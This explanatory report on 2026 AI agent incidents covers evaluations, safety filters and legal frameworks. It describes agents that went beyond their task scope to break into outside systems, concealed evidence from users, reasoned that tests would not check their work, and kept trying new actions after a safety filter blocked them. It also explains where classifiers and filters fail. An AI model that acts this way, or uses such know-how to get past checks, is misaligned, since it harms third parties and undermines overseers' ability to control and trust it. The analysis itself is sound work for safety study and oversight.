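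METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026) lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. METR scores each case on overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope) and deception (what it did to avoid detection or conceal evidence). Both were present in 25 of the 44. In five, the deception could have fooled the user even on closer review. METR found no case in which an agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44.

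The 44 incidents can't be used to estimate how often such incidents occur. METR took 18 from its own capability evaluations, choosing the most interesting of more than 100 solutions it had judged to be cheating. Another 21 came from the system cards that Anthropic publishes with its models, three from an OpenAI blog post, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. A developer that publishes more will therefore appear more often. Claude Opus 4.7 also helped score the incidents, seven of which came from its own system card. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe cases.

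The evidence on whether learned habits carry over is mixed. There is some evidence that they can from OpenAI's research model, which went back to its improvised channels after the company rebuilt the mirror, and from Anthropic's reward-hacking version of Opus 4.8.

The results of Anthropic's search through the training of Claude Mythos 5 are harder to interpret. A classifier looked for episodes in which the model recognised a constraint and then found reasons not to follow it. In 42% of the flagged episodes, the model reasoned that the tests wouldn't check. The share of all episodes with such reasoning fell from 3.4% early in training to 2.0% late in training. Anthropic doesn't know how closely these mild cases relate to the attack through PyPI.

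Researchers call the covert pursuit of misaligned goals scheming. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, lists scheming among the behaviours seen in the 2026 incidents and places the incidents at Level 2 on a scale of loss of control that runs from 0 to 4. The published findings clearly support some other behaviours on the list, such as deception and unauthorised acquisition of resources, but they don't support scheming if the word implies that the agents had goals of their own.

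They can't rule it out either, since an agent that hid its aims well would leave little trace of them. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) points out that evaluations built to provoke scheming may produce behaviour that doesn't occur in real use.

METR has proposed investigations that could help distinguish a model's habits from its aims. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, outside researchers would need to run the models themselves, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, and search the training data for earlier examples. They could also train a model without part of that data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months.

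### Why access is useful for almost any goal

Long before these incidents, researchers predicted that an agent with a harmless goal might break into computers. Omohundro (2008) begins *The Basic AI Drives* with a robot built to play chess, and argues that without special precautions it would try to break into other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone else's safety. It would do this because more resources would help it play better chess, even though nobody had programmed it to.

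Bostrom (2012) argues more generally in *The Superintelligent Will* that some intermediate aims would make success more likely across a wide range of final goals and situations, so we should expect many intelligent agents to pursue them. He calls this instrumental convergence, and one of his examples is acquiring resources. For an agent on a computer network, resources include passwords and administrator accounts.

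The argument holds only if the agent chooses its actions at least partly for their effect on its goal. Extra access must also make success more likely, and the agent must recognise this and have some way of getting that access. The gain must outweigh everything else that affects the agent's choice, such as a rule it has learned to respect or the risk of detection.

An agent can gain more from seeking extra access when it can't complete its task without it. Suppose an agent would succeed with probability p using its current access and with probability q if it had more. If an attempt to get more access works with probability a, and a failed attempt leaves p unchanged, trying raises the agent's chance of success by a(q − p). If the attempt has an even chance of working, and extra access would raise the agent's chance of success from 90% to 95%, trying adds 2.5 percentage points. If the task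 is impossible with the current access, and extra access would give a 30% chance of success, the same attempt adds 15 points. Real agents don't do this calculation, but it may help explain why so many of the incidents began with a task that the agent couldn't complete.

Researchers dispute how far the argument predicts behaviour. Turner and colleagues (2021) proved in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* that keeping more options open is best for most goals in certain idealised environments. Their theorems concern perfect decision-makers, which language models are not. Gallow (2024) examined Bostrom's list in *Instrumental Divergence* by imagining agents with randomly chosen desires. Gallow found that such agents, if rational, would tend to make choices that give them more choices later, but would have no general tendency to acquire resources.

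Rules and training matter too. In AISI's July evaluation, every agent had a hard task and an open internet connection, and many would have found improper access useful. Even so, 112 of the 122 runs contained no unsanctioned action.

None of the premises requires an agent to have aims of its own. The goal of capturing a flag is enough to give an agent a reason to obtain someone else's password. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* observes that agents can cause damage without an independent agenda, needing only a broad enough goal and access to the real world. In AISI's incident, malicious code would have harmed the open-source maintainers just as much whether the agent was pursuing a flag or something more sinister.

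The difference matters more when choosing a remedy. An agent that is only trying to finish its task has no reason to continue afterward, and a clear rule or a working exit command may stop it sooner. Retraining is the natural response to a bad habit. An agent with hidden aims would be much harder to deal with, because it would have a reason to behave well whenever it suspected a test.

### How much of this is ordinary security

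Some security practitioners think the incidents need no new theory. McKerchar, for example, sees a familiar kind of containment failure. The agents in Anthropic's incidents got in through weak passwords, reused credentials and pages that should not have been public. The controls that stop human attackers would have stopped them too. AISI's advice to businesses is mostly standard security practice, and a cautious maintainer was enough to defeat an attack by AISI's agent.

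This is right about the victims' defences, though some of them only just held. But McKerchar doesn't defend the misuse model, and warns that a company that points an agent at its own systems may find the agent attacking its suppliers, the danger in the table's right-hand column. Ordinary security measures, such as narrow permissions, work well against that danger, but people have to think of applying them to a test.

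Another objection is that the models attacked because the testers asked them to. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Schneier concludes from AISI's prompt that the models found loopholes in the rules without breaking them, and compares them to a genie that grants a wish in a way the wisher didn't want. A commenter on the post quotes another part of AISI's instructions, which told agents not to give up if their first approach failed and to try different methods.

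Loopholes explain much of AISI's incident, but they can't explain the attack on Hugging Face, which the agents recognised as out of scope. A stranger harmed by an agent would also take little comfort from learning that it had exploited a loophole. If anything, Schneier's reading makes the agent more worrying, because it could harm someone without breaking a rule or having any aim of its own.

A remaining question is whether agents do such things when nobody has told them to hack. Anthropic thinks the behaviour in its incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, although its simulations provoked some escape attempts during software and data work. METR believes that most of the 24 incidents its list takes from public documents happened during real use rather than in tests. Many of those documents give few details, so it is hard to tell how serious the incidents were.

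### Whether misuse safeguards would have helped

Anthropic checked whether the safeguards in its products would have stopped its three main incidents. It ran the transcripts through the cyber classifiers of three released models, and every classifier would have blocked every incident. The classifiers triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, on the instructions and before the agent had done anything. When run on only the agents' actions, each classifier still flagged more than 40% of turns in each transcript, and one flagged turn is enough to end a session.

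This is weaker support for the misuse model than it seems, because the classifiers detect hacking, which the agent had been assigned to do. They would have ended the exercise just as quickly if the agent had attacked only its fictional target, so leaving them on would have prevented the test as well as the incident.

Anthropic also tried the filter from the automatic mode of Claude Code, its coding product. This filter checks each action before the agent carries it out. When it blocks an action, it gives the agent a reason, and the agent can then try another. Anthropic restarted a small number of runs from the point where the filter had blocked an action to see what the models would do next.

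| Model | Actions the filter would have blocked | What the model did after a block |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | Often tried a similar action and ran into another block |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | Generally stopped attacking the real company but kept gathering information |
| Internal research model | 7% | Rarely continued the attack |

Anthropic believes the filter would have stopped Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7, but the research model would mostly have got through. If each of its actions had an independent 7% chance of being blocked, the model would have about a 48% chance of completing ten in a row. Anthropic suggests that the run looked like a normal capture-the-flag exercise, which the filter's instructions allowed. The prompt hadn't specified which machines belonged to the exercise, and the filter needed that information.

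After three blocks in a row, Claude Code asks the user whether to approve the action. This is sensible when a programmer is at their desk, but a test that runs unattended for 30 hours would need someone on call to answer.

Anthropic uses neither safeguard in its security evaluations because both would interrupt the evaluations too often. Anthropic says the monitors it has since built to detect sandbox escapes catch them reliably, but as with OpenAI's monitors, that is weak evidence of how they will handle something new.

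A cyber classifier would also miss harm that doesn't resemble a cyberattack. In a business simulation, Claude Fable 5 reasoned its way into fixing prices, although it had earlier called the practice unethical. A refund to the wrong customer would get past both the classifier and a sandbox. The defences against misuse and against overreach therefore overlap mainly when an overreaching agent acts like a hacker, and security testers have to switch off the defences that cover that case.

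### What safety frameworks and the law cover

Developers' safety frameworks, which set rules for dangerous capabilities, separate human misuse from threats posed by the model itself to some extent. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists safeguards against malicious users separately from safeguards against a misaligned model. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 also distinguishes misuse from the risk that a model undermines its operators' control, and it extends safety reviews to some large internal deployments.

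Testing before release gets less attention. OpenAI's framework required safeguards before deployment for models with "High" capability, but it required them during development only for models that reached the next level, "Critical". It also focused on severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The break-in at Hugging Face was far below that threshold. Both frameworks predate the 2026 incidents, and developers revise these documents often.

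Anthropic had a monitor meant mainly to catch catastrophic sabotage by its own models, so it wasn't thinking only of malicious users. Its pre-release tests still gave no warning of misalignment this severe. Anthropic says it had never tried a security exercise that couldn't be solved within its scope and that contained both signs of being simulated and signs of being real. It has since added one.

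The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta declined. For the most capable models, the code lists cyber offence and loss of control as separate risks that developers must assess. It describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The 2026 incidents fit this description only partly, because the agents went where nobody had directed them, but AISI shut its runs down within an hour of the alert.

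It is not entirely clear whether these rules cover tests run before a model's release. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess risks from development as well as from release and use. It also exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. The Act doesn't specify how this exemption applies to a test that was supposed to stay in a laboratory but reached the real world by accident, perhaps with a model that the company never releases.

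In the United States, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) sent Meta a letter questioning its containment and monitoring. The office also raised the issue of how Meta authorises reduced safeguards during a test, which Meta would have little reason to examine if its threat model covered only malicious users.

It is also not settled who is liable when an agent under test harms an outsider. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler names authority, attribution, accountability and evidence as the emerging legal questions after the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI. An agent can't be sued, so a claim would have to be against the people or companies behind it. In Irregular's exercises, the developer supplied a model without its usual safeguards and Irregular built the environment with the open connection, so each could blame the other. An injured company would need to show what each had authorised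 and which agent did the damage, and the best evidence is in transcripts that the developer and the tester hold.
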